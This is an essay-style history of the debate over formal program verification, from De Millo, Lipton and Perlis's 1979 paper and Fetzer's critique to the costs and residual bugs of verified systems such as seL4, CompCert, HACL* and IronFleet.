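In his best argument, Maurer compared verifiers to compilers. Programmers had once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and some complained that compilers took over this fascinating work and did it without humour. By 1979 nobody read the instructions that a compiler produced, because people trusted the compiler. Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis declined to answer the letters paragraph by paragraph and did not respond to this argument.

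The comparison shows that people can reasonably rely on something nobody has read. But they trust compilers because they use them every day and often notice when a compiled program misbehaves. Verifiers had no such record in 1979, and their mistakes would be harder to notice. If a verifier wrongly approves a program, the mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails.

Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia raised a related point in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Suppose someone wrote a verifier in Euclid, the language intended for verification, and ran it on itself. A result of "Verified" would give no reason to trust the verifier, because a faulty one that approved everything would produce the same result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis agreed that Abramson's point was technically correct, but did not think it made verification meaningless. They were more troubled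 by valuable programs to which the social process could not apply.

Maurer also calculated that a computer could check *Principia Mathematica*, the paper's example of how hopeless formal proof is in practice, in less than two hours. He assumed 1,907 pages of formulas with 35 lines to a page, 100,000 machine instructions to check each line, and a computer that performed a million instructions a second. But somebody still has to write the 66,745 lines, which was the laborious part for Whitehead and Russell. Maurer thought that filling in all the formal detail made a proof ten to a hundred times longer, if it could use known results. In a 1963 thesis, for example, a short paragraph of algebra became 63 steps.

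De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited complexity results about proofs too long for any conceivable computer. Dijkstra and Maurer both replied that these results matter only if proofs about ordinary programs are among the impossible ones, which nobody had shown. Maurer compared the argument with an older one from the halting problem. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs do, including one for division.

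Maurer agreed that full automation was out of the question for all but the simplest programs, but said that a verifier could still be useful if people helped it. For programs in machine language, this help usually took at least as many lines as the program itself. So the paper was right about the verifiers of its time, and the defenders had shown only that its theoretical argument did not rule out better ones.

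### Who would catch a wrong specification?

The 1977 version of the paper stated that the step from specification to program must stay informal. Dijkstra replied that people had already derived programs formally from their specifications. His reply is a good answer to the sentence he quoted, but it doesn't answer the objection in the 1979 version, which concerned the step from what people want to anything formal.

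Maurer conceded this objection. He distinguished between whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved, and in practice more mistakes are of the second kind. Maurer said that most people in the field, himself included, had long overlooked this, but that the older view had been obsolete for at least two years. He expected verified programs to have bugs that came from following the specification exactly, much as union members who work to rule follow their rules. For example, a program might post a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it.

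If most mistakes are in specifications, proofs might not save much work. Richard Hill, who worked for the market-research company A. C. Nielsen, supplied the only survey figures in the letters. In a 1978 survey, 69 data-processing organisations spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Enhancements that users had asked for took 40% of this time, or about 19% of all staff hours. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of it, or about 8% of all staff hours. Hill concluded that programmers needed better ways to avoid wrong specifications much more urgently than they needed proofs.

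The figures support Hill, but they leave out debugging done before a program went into use, and they measure hours rather than the harm bugs cause. Hill would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. That is sensible for someone who works with market statistics, but not for an airline.

### Large programs, changing programs and the cost

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had found "no reason to believe" that a big verification could be the sum of small ones. Maurer thought they did not know how proofs about subroutines work. A subroutine is a piece of program that other pieces can call. As in Gypsy, a proof about a program can rely on the specifications of its subroutines. A main program with n subroutines therefore needs only n + 1 proofs.

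Maurer admitted that this works cleanly only if a subroutine receives copies of the values it needs. It is harder when the subroutine receives the memory locations of those values instead. Brian Hayes gave an example in American Scientist (2002). The instruction x = y + 1 seems to change only x, but if x and y name the same location, it also changes y.

Maurer gave a similar answer about changing programs. Altering one bit can ruin a program, but the new program is then wrong and should have no proof. If a programmer carefully turns one correct program into another, the untouched subroutines keep their specifications and proofs. Maurer expected the change to the proof to be larger than the change to the program, "but not that much bigger". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied only that programs have no continuity, so talk of scaling up makes no sense. Maurer's argument depends on good specifications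 for the parts, but it does not assume that small edits have small effects, so their reply does not answer it. However, Maurer had no records of anyone repairing a proof, so his expectation was as untested as theirs.

Maurer agreed that nobody had verified a Cobol system that printed real cheques. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, if someone would explain to him how it worked, and remarked that verification had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". A program of 100,000 lines, then considered large, fills about 2,000 pages, so verifying it at Maurer's price would have cost about $10 million, though he expected later proofs to be cheaper than the first.

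De Millo, Lipton and Perlis demanded objective evidence, but neither Dijkstra nor Maurer had any showing that verified software failed less often. Dijkstra complained that the 1979 paper confused loving perfection with claiming to have achieved it. Maurer cited his own 1976 proof of a flight-director program for an airborne computer, but did not say whether the proof had found any errors or how the program had performed. He also argued that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had collapsed because engineers of the day did not try to prove that their bridges would stand. The three authors called this a complete distortion of fact.

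### What De Millo and Lipton thought later

In 2019 Harry Lewis, a computer scientist at Harvard, was preparing a collection of classic papers, and a colleague urged him to leave out the 1979 paper because of its "polemical overreach". Lipton admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but defended its main point, which he now restated as the claim that a proof should explain why something is true and lead to new results. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, proved the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, and then found several more proofs, which he would have had no reason to do if a proof were merely a check.

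Lipton also compared two results about the densest way to pack spheres. Thomas Hales settled the question in three dimensions with a proof so hard to referee that he later produced a formal one. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions was so clear that other mathematicians understood it in days, and within a week it led to a solution in twenty-four dimensions. This is a good reason to prefer proofs like Viazovska's in mathematics, but a weaker reason to reject formal proofs of software, because an airline passenger needs the flight software to work and doesn't need to learn anything from its proof. The engineers who maintain the software do need to understand it, but they can learn how it works from other documents.

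Lewis also moderated the online event in June 2021 at which De Millo and Lipton defended the paper. According to the blog post *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, the discussion suggested that their points might be more relevant than ever, since programs now ran to millions of lines and did more things at once. Lipton told a story about proving that a program met its specification and then finding that every possible program would have met it. An audience member pointed out that several people in verification had won Turing Awards, and De Millo answered that academic prizes were a poor measure of success. One reader of the post asked why anyone would expect insight from three people who did not work in the field.

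Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, reduced the argument to two claims, that correctness for real systems is terribly complex and full of special cases, and that the proof methods of mathematics do not suit huge, complicated statements. This is more modest than the 1979 paper's prediction that verification was bound to fail, and Lipton ended by asking whether there should be some middle ground. The second claim also depends on whether a person or a machine has to work through the special cases. Neither De Millo nor Lipton appears to have written since 2024 about proofs by AI systems. The 2021 discussion came closest, concluding that help from computers was the only hope for proofs of correctness, but that computers would have trouble with large programs.

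### Did the paper hold verification back?

According to the same 2021 blog post, the paper had a large effect, reducing funding for verification and the number of students encouraged to enter the field. The post gives no sums, dates or funding agencies. A professor who had co-written a long survey of verification commented angrily that the paper had caused many people to lose their jobs, also without details. The blogger replied that it might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people stopped working on a problem it had called hopeless and so made little progress. The agreement between the paper's admirers and one of its fiercest critics is some evidence for this story, but they may all have heard it from the same people.

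Historians have done little to test it. Thomas Haigh wrote in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* that most of the field's history still existed only in the memories of those who took part. The closest to a satisfactory history Haigh knew of was *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie based on dozens of interviews. Reviewers of MacKenzie's book attributed the field's disappointments to the difficulty of the work. Hayes thought that practical obstacles, such as two names for one place in memory, usually defeated proofs long before philosophical objections like James Fetzer's could matter. Richard Clayton wrote in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* that the 1979 paper "still rings true" to a working programmer because real specifications and code are messy and keep changing.

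Demand may also have been weak because most software worked tolerably well without proofs, which MacKenzie noted and named the Hoare paradox. Hoare later wrote that he and his colleagues had been wrong to expect programmers to embrace formal methods gratefully, because the world did not suffer much from the kind of problem their research was meant to solve.

The field also continued after 1979. According to Haigh, the phrase "formal methods" became more common from the mid-1970s and was well established by about 1990. From 1986, a course at the University of Manchester used a textbook that taught beginners to write formal specifications. Haigh took the course in 1991 and recalled that it did not ask students to prove that their programs met the specifications. A publisher had warned the inventor of the method taught there that putting "formal" in a book's title would halve its sales. The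 change of emphasis from proofs to specifications fits the paper's criticisms, but cost could also explain it, given Maurer's price of $10,000 for two pages.

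## Were real systems ever verified, and at what cost?

De Millo and colleagues wrote that "the only really fetching defense ever offered for verification" was scaling up from proofs of small algorithms to proofs of large systems. They did not believe this would happen, and in 1979 nobody had a verified working system to show them.

For years, attempts to verify real systems went much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes several. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. They had to simplify the code so much that it ran about ten times slower. The Provably Secure Operating System project never produced a substantial proof about its code. The first finished proof of this kind covered 320 lines of artificial assembly code for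 a highly idealised system.

### seL4, an operating system built to be proved

An operating-system kernel runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can crash or expose everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that the C code always does what its specification requires, even if the programs running on it are malicious. It follows that seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

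The proof relied on assumptions about the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware. It also left out the code that starts the system, so it covered about 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof. The group reports in *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* that it has since extended the proof to the compiled binary code and to security properties.

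The team described the same system three times, in increasing detail. The descriptions differ, for example, in how they treat the scheduler, which chooses which running task (thread) gets the processor next.

| Layer | What the scheduler does | Size of the whole layer in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | Searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that is ready | 13,000 lines |
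| C code | Does the same with arrays and pointers | 15,000 lines |

A lower layer refines the one above it if the upper layer allows everything the lower one can do. A scheduler that takes the first ready thread in the highest queue refines one that may pick any ready thread, because the thread it takes is always ready.

To prove refinement for the whole system, the team defined which states of the lower layer correspond to which states of the upper one. They then showed that whenever two states correspond and the lower layer takes a step, the upper layer can take a step that leads to corresponding states again. By induction, every run of the lower layer matches a permitted run of the upper one. The team proved one theorem that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines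 the abstract specification, and the team did not have to relate C pointers directly to the abstract specification.

Within each layer, the proof also divides into smaller proofs along the boundaries of functions, each with its own preconditions and postconditions, much as Maurer had said a proof about subroutines would. But these smaller proofs depended heavily on one another. For example, the waiting threads form a list in which each entry points to its neighbours. The team had to show that the functions that edit the list keep these links right, and that no other function in seL4 damages them. They proved more than 150 such invariants, most of them interrelated, and showed that every operation preserves them. This took about 80% of the work on the first refinement.

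De Millo and colleagues were right that a real system is more than a collection of small programs. A change in one place can break something far away, as in their butterfly story, but they were wrong to think that this ruled out a proof. It made the proof longer, because somebody had to check each distant effect, and a machine could keep track of which ones were left to check.

The team also made the job easier by designing seL4 for verification, which they could not have done if they had been asked to verify a finished operating system. It runs on a single processor and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. The programmers also avoided some features of C, such as the goto statement. These choices did not make seL4 slow. It passed a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the fast message-passing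 code used to get that result had not yet been verified.

### What seL4 cost

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the kernel itself and 9 on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the code had taken only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take 8 person-years, including the proof, about twice the estimate for building one conventionally without a proof.

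NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, put the cost of seL4 at $6 million. It compared this with $87 million for certifying the same code at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. The larger figure is an estimate from a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, and nobody paid it. Maurer's 1979 offer of $10,000 for two pages comes to about $100 a line, or roughly $300 in 2009 money. seL4 cost about $700 a line, including tools, so Maurer's guess was within a factor of three.

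De Millo and colleagues had also asked for objective evidence that verification finds errors. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in seL4's C code before the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing mistakes, but many could have crashed the system or let an attacker in. The comparison favors the proof, which took 11 person-years, more effort than anyone had spent on testing.

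### Two verified compilers

A proof about C code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that was written and verified in Coq. The article appeared in July 2009 in the Communications of the ACM, which had published De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument against verification in 1979.

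The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, which is whether it stops and what it exchanges with the outside world. If CompCert translates a source program S into a machine program T without reporting an error, and S runs with behaviour B, then T also runs with behaviour B. The theorem does not cover programs that do something undefined, such as reading outside an array. It also allows CompCert to refuse a program. Leroy pointed out that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless, so somebody still has to test that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

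CompCert's proof is closer than seL4's to a simple combination of small proofs. In 2009 the compiler translated programs in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Leroy's team proved each pass separately, in 1,500 to 3,000 lines. Leroy called combining these proofs trivial, since if each pass preserves a program's behaviour, so does the whole sequence. The method works because every intermediate language has an exact definition, which gives each pass a short specification: the output program must behave like the input program.

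For one difficult step, the CompCert team verified a checker instead of the code that performs the step. A compiler has to fit many values into the processor's few registers without giving the same register to two values that the program needs at the same time. In CompCert, unverified code proposes an assignment, and a small verified checker stops compilation if the assignment is wrong. Checking an assignment is much easier than finding one, and the checker is much easier to prove correct than the code that proposes the assignment.

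The definition of CompCert's source language took 1,100 lines, whereas De Millo and colleagues had written that the specification of any reasonable compiler fills volumes. The definition left out some awkward parts of C, though later versions added most of them. The whole development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the proof had since grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years of work.

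Kästner and colleagues describe how the engine maker MTU adopted CompCert for the software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. The CompCert website reports that the compiler qualified in March 2026 for use on an avionics computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners. On a small set of tests, the code it generated ran about 12% slower than code from GCC, the usual free compiler, at GCC's second level of optimisation.

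The verification of CakeML, a compiler for a version of the programming language ML, extends further, down to the compiler's own machine code. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe 12 intermediate languages and a proof written in the proof assistant HOL4. They also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which gave them a theorem about the bytes of the compiler's machine code. HOL4 checks every step, so the theorem does not depend on trusting the compiler, as it would with Abramson's verifier that approves itself.

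In *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (2021), Magnus Myreen lists programs that the project verified down to machine code, including versions of standard Unix tools and a program that checks vote counts. For a small processor called Silver, the proofs extend to the processor's design. Early theorems did not rule out a program running out of memory and stopping, but later work made it possible to rule this out for particular programs. Myreen gives no figure for the labour, which would be hard to work out because the project ran for several years without its own funding and people joined out of interest.

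### Cryptography in everyday use

Many more people rely on HACL\*, a library of cryptographic routines that Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Jonathan Protzenko and Benjamin Beurdouche published in 2017. They proved that each routine computes what its published standard requires and never reads or writes outside its memory. They also proved that each routine avoids branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, because an attacker might learn a secret by timing them. Mozilla added some of the code to Firefox the same year, and the Linux kernel and Python later included parts of it.

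The first version had about 7,000 lines of C, which a tool generated from about 23,000 lines of F\*. F\* is a language that combines code with proofs and passes much of the proving to an automated prover. The simpler routines took about a person-week each, but three that do arithmetic on very large numbers took several person-months. The routines implement algorithms with short, stable specifications, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had never denied that people could prove algorithms correct. But they had expected such proofs to be informal and separate from production software, and this proof came with code that browsers run every day.

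### Hardware and the Pentium bug

Chip makers adopted proof more readily than programmers did, partly because of a division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that the chip sometimes divided incorrectly. It found the digits of a quotient using a lookup table, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Most divisions did not use the bad entries, so Intel's tests missed them. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip and set aside $475 million.

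A chip maker cannot send out a correction to a circuit as a programmer can to software, so the industry had to weigh the large cost of the bug against the cost of proofs. AMD, Intel's main rival, had J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and Tom Lynch prove that the division routine of its next processor was correct. Intel built its own group for verifying arithmetic. In 2009 its engineers reported that proof had replaced much of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions. Chip designers also routinely use automatic tools to check that an optimised circuit computes the same function as the original.

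Circuits suit verification because each has a fixed number of bits, so an automatic tool can often settle a question about one without anyone inventing an invariant. Arithmetic units also have short specifications that everyone agrees on. Even so, most proofs cover only one unit or one property. Klein and colleagues mention a proof that the AAMP7 microprocessor keeps the data of separate programs apart. The proof was about a detailed model of the design, which people compared by eye with the processor's low-level code.

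### Most software worked without proofs

Meanwhile, programmers were writing many millions of lines of code that nobody verified, and most of it worked well enough. Hoare (1996) set out to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He recalled that twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs, but this prediction had failed. Delivered programs still had between one and ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines that engineers updated thousands of times a year. MacKenzie had examined several thousand deaths connected with reliance on computers and could attribute only about ten to software errors.

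Hoare credited practices that other engineers had long used. Managers made designers defend their work before a group of colleagues at each stage. Testers ran planned tests, which Hoare thought were most useful for exposing poor methods and careless programmers, who could then improve or move to other work.

Programmers also fixed bugs as they turned up. Hoare suggested that this worked surprisingly well because some bugs cause failures almost at once and the others hardly ever do. People use programs in much the same ways every day, so the first kind appear early. Hoare made a rough calculation about the others. If a typical remaining error would cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and customers report 100 new errors a year, the system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Correcting 100 a year would take 1,000 years to remove a fifth, so after a certain point it is better to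 leave them alone.

Finally, programmers over-engineered their systems by checking for conditions that should never arise, ignoring suspicious messages and arranging for quick restarts. In one kind of telephone system, programs that looked for implausible data and reset it to safe values increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. The resets occasionally lost a call, and similar losses would be less acceptable in air-traffic control.

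Much of this agrees with the 1979 paper. Design review is a social process, and De Millo and colleagues had admired the safety margins in bridges. Hoare agreed that proof had played only a small direct part but thought the theory behind it had mattered a great deal. IBM's managers, for example, adopted structured programming, which avoids jumps from one place in a program to another, after a theorem showed that jumps are never necessary. Compilers check that each variable holds only values of its declared type, which amounts to a very narrow proof about every program they accept. Hoare based his account largely on conversations with programmers and managers and had no way to measure how much each practice contributed.

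Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) points out that Hoare left out the people who operate these systems and keep them running. The word "operator" appears in Hoare's paper only in the phrase "operator error".

Security is a more serious problem for Hoare's explanation. A bug that does little harm in ordinary use can become dangerous when attackers look for it, because they try inputs that ordinary users never do. John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, returned to Hoare's question in a blog post with the same title as Hoare's paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He wrote that the industry was stuck with releasing software and patching it later, and that nobody had a better way out than full verification of security properties. He added that such proofs remained "almost unbelievably difficult" for real systems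 and had not become a mainstream way to improve software.

### Possible, expensive and rare

The 1979 paper imagined about 66 lines of proof for each line of code. The real figures were lower and varied a lot.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| CompCert, 2009 | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 5 | 3 person-years |
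| HACL\*, 2017 | about 7,000 | about 23,000, including the source code | 3 | from a person-week to several person-months per routine |

By 2009 at the latest, someone had verified a system large and flexible enough for a real task, which disproved the claim that nobody could. Browsers later ran verified code, and MTU used a verified compiler for nuclear plant control software. Such systems have had bugs near their edges, and keeping their proofs up to date takes work, but neither problem makes the claim true.

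De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's doubts about resources held up much better. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of about 8,700 lines to take six person-years of proof. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take nearly 7,000 person-years, and probably more, since larger systems have more parts that can interfere with one another. *CakeML* (Kumar, Norrish and colleagues, 2017) described two extremes in the field. People proved full correctness by hand for programs of thousands of lines, while automatic tools looked for simple bugs in programs of millions.

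The verified kernels, compilers, cryptographic routines and arithmetic circuits all have fairly stable specifications, and many other programs depend on them, so one expensive proof can serve many users. De Millo and colleagues had recommended concentrating on general components of this kind, though they did not recommend proving them correct. None of these systems resembles the French railway's payroll, and hardly anyone had tried to verify software like that.

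## What can still go wrong in a program that has been proved correct?

In September 1988 the Communications of the ACM published a second attack on program verification. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility". Three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, reduced the argument to three steps, which Barwise reprinted:

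1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can do this for algorithms, which no machine can run, but not for programs that a machine can run.
3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee that programs are reliable.

Fetzer accepted this summary, as long as the first step described what verifiers believed.

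The second step matters most. An algorithm is an abstract object, like a triangle, so facts about it follow from definitions. A running program is a physical process in a machine, and we can learn how machines behave only by observing them, which never gives certainty. For example, Hoare's axioms imply that the division program leaves remainder 2 when it divides 17 by 5, but a particular chip might give a different result because it overheats or has a faulty circuit. Fetzer called a proof about abstract objects an absolute verification, which is conclusive. He thought physical systems allowed only relative verification, which depends on assumptions about the machine and is never conclusive.

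Fetzer thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view, they had confused real proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish, and the social process only decides which sketches someone could expand into real proofs. His own objection was that a proof of a program establishes nothing certain about the chip, however many mathematicians have read it. A perfect chip would remove that objection, but not the 1979 paper's complaint that proofs of programs go unread.

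### A proof about a model

The magazine received many letters. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and attacked the decision to publish it. One of them was Donald Good, who had led the work on Gypsy. They wrote that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had expressed the idea without using the phrase. The editor, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

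Fetzer had some grounds for this. Hoare had written in 1969 that programming was an exact science, in which one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. A newsgroup post, *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)* (1986), quotes him calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring correctness, though he went on to qualify this. But Fetzer and Barwise both quoted Hoare selectively. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that the 1969 sentence referred to running a program "in any given environment", words that Barwise left out. Fetzer also quoted a later passage in which Hoare described computers as mathematical machines, but left out the admission that followed it, that "all the actual evidence is against them".

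Barwise thought that Fetzer clearly distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it, but that verifiers sometimes confused the two. A proof establishes something about the model, and people usually learn from experience whether the real system behaves like the model. The same is true of all applied mathematics, including the calculations astronomers use to predict eclipses. Barwise thought the models used in program proofs were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Bevier, Smith and Young argued similarly that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but that if this ruled out useful proofs about computers, it would also rule out physics.

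On this view, verification shows that a program will do what its specification requires if the specification is right, the tools are sound and the machine behaves like the model. Fetzer's argument works against anyone who leaves out these conditions. Paulson wrote in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that it is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Fetzer came close to this position in his reply to the ten researchers. He denied having called verification useless, and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about a microprocessor called Viper, also criticised exaggerated claims about verified hardware. Fetzer praised her paper, but she had co-signed a letter rejecting his analysis.

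Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a quicker refutation. Every program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that requires nothing, and the proof takes one step. This shows that "impossible" was too strong, but it doesn't help with any specification people care about.

Barwise was more worried about the world outside the computer. An air traffic control system can compute exactly what its designers intended and still fail because they did not anticipate some situation or unusual user. Proving that the whole system works would require a model of the users' beliefs, wishes and physical abilities. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer, or the solar system, was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

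The editor asked John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective. They accused verifiers of overselling their work and Fetzer of expecting the wrong thing from it. In their view, a proof is evidence that a program will work, because it rules out certain kinds of error. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the conditions fail, which people can investigate.

### What the proof leaves to trust

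The trusted base of a typical verified program has seven parts.

| Part | What must be true of it |
|---|---|
| Specification | It expresses what people want from the program |
| Proof tools | They accept only correct proofs, and they report failures |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code requires |
| Model of the surroundings | The real processor, disk and network behave as the proof assumes |
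| Runtime system and libraries | The code that comes with the programming language, for example to allocate memory, works |
| Unverified code | The rest of the program passes the right data to the verified part |
| Hardware | The processor carries out its instructions correctly |

The last part failed in the Pentium, which had five wrong table entries. A program with a flawless proof could still have printed a wrong quotient on that chip.

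Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, what the team still tested. Klein said they test code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

### Random tests of C compilers

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If most compilers agreed and one did not, the one that differed was probably wrong.

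This works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer grow too large, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. In another 52 situations, the compiler may choose between several results. Csmith must avoid all these cases, so it analyses each program while generating it, which accounts for most of the tool's complexity.

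The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used free compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the compiled function returned true. A proof that the function's source code was correct would not have prevented this error.

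CompCert had bugs too, including six that silently produced wrong code. All six were in its unverified front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the verified passes. One affected the test −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the test should always be true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false.

Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof was correct only for a processor without it. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected the instruction.

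Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle passes, which transform and optimise the program, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. CompCert's middle passes have proofs, and the team found no bugs there in about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence, since they designed Csmith mainly to test such passes. It does not cover floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, which Csmith's programs did not use. After the first bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors with Csmith.

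Yang and colleagues had not built CompCert, and they ran the same kind of test on it as on its unverified competitors, so their findings are the kind of objective evidence that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for. Lipton's blog quoted the result in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers, often so that it keeps working if one crashes. The servers keep their copies of the data consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research prototypes. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated or reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. They also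 checked each prototype for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

They found 16 bugs.

| System | Lines of code | In the protocol | In the specification | In the proof tools | At the interface with unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The interface is a layer, typically a few hundred lines long, that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Most of its bugs came from wrong assumptions about how the network and disk behave. For example, Verdi saved a copy of its data to disk after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a server crash between the two steps lost the data. The software was meant to survive crashes, but nine of the 11 interface bugs could make servers crash or hang.

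The worst tool bug was in the program that built IronFleet. It ran a verifier, which relied on an automated prover, and then read the verifier's report. If the prover crashed, the verifier reported first that it had found no errors and then that the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading after the first message, so whenever the prover crashed it approved any program, even one that asserted something false. The developers distributed IronFleet with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. A user could therefore have received the kind of worthless "VERIFIED" that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had imagined, although the cause was the build program's misreading of the report rather than an error in the prover's reasoning.

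IronFleet's code carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap in the specification and did not consider it a bug.

One of Verdi's eight bugs was in code that Coq had generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran a function to list the missing entries. The function called itself once for each entry until it ran out of stack memory and crashed the server running it. The theorem was still true, but of a model in which stack memory never runs out. Barwise's distinction therefore applies inside verified code as well as where it meets unverified code. People who say that nobody has found bugs in verified code usually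 mean that nobody has found such code violating a proved property.

The team spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified distributed systems. They declined to compare total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger, did much more and had many more users. But they had a good explanation for the difference in protocol bugs. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, while a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain another mistake that hides it.

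### Cryptography and compression in 2026

HACL\*, the cryptographic library in Firefox, has a longer record in everyday use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes its first nine years. By then the library included 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C, some of it for particular kinds of computer. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C.

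Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a newer library written in the programming language Rust. Bhargavan wrote that only part of libcrux was verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in that part. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, replied the same day. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) listed three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

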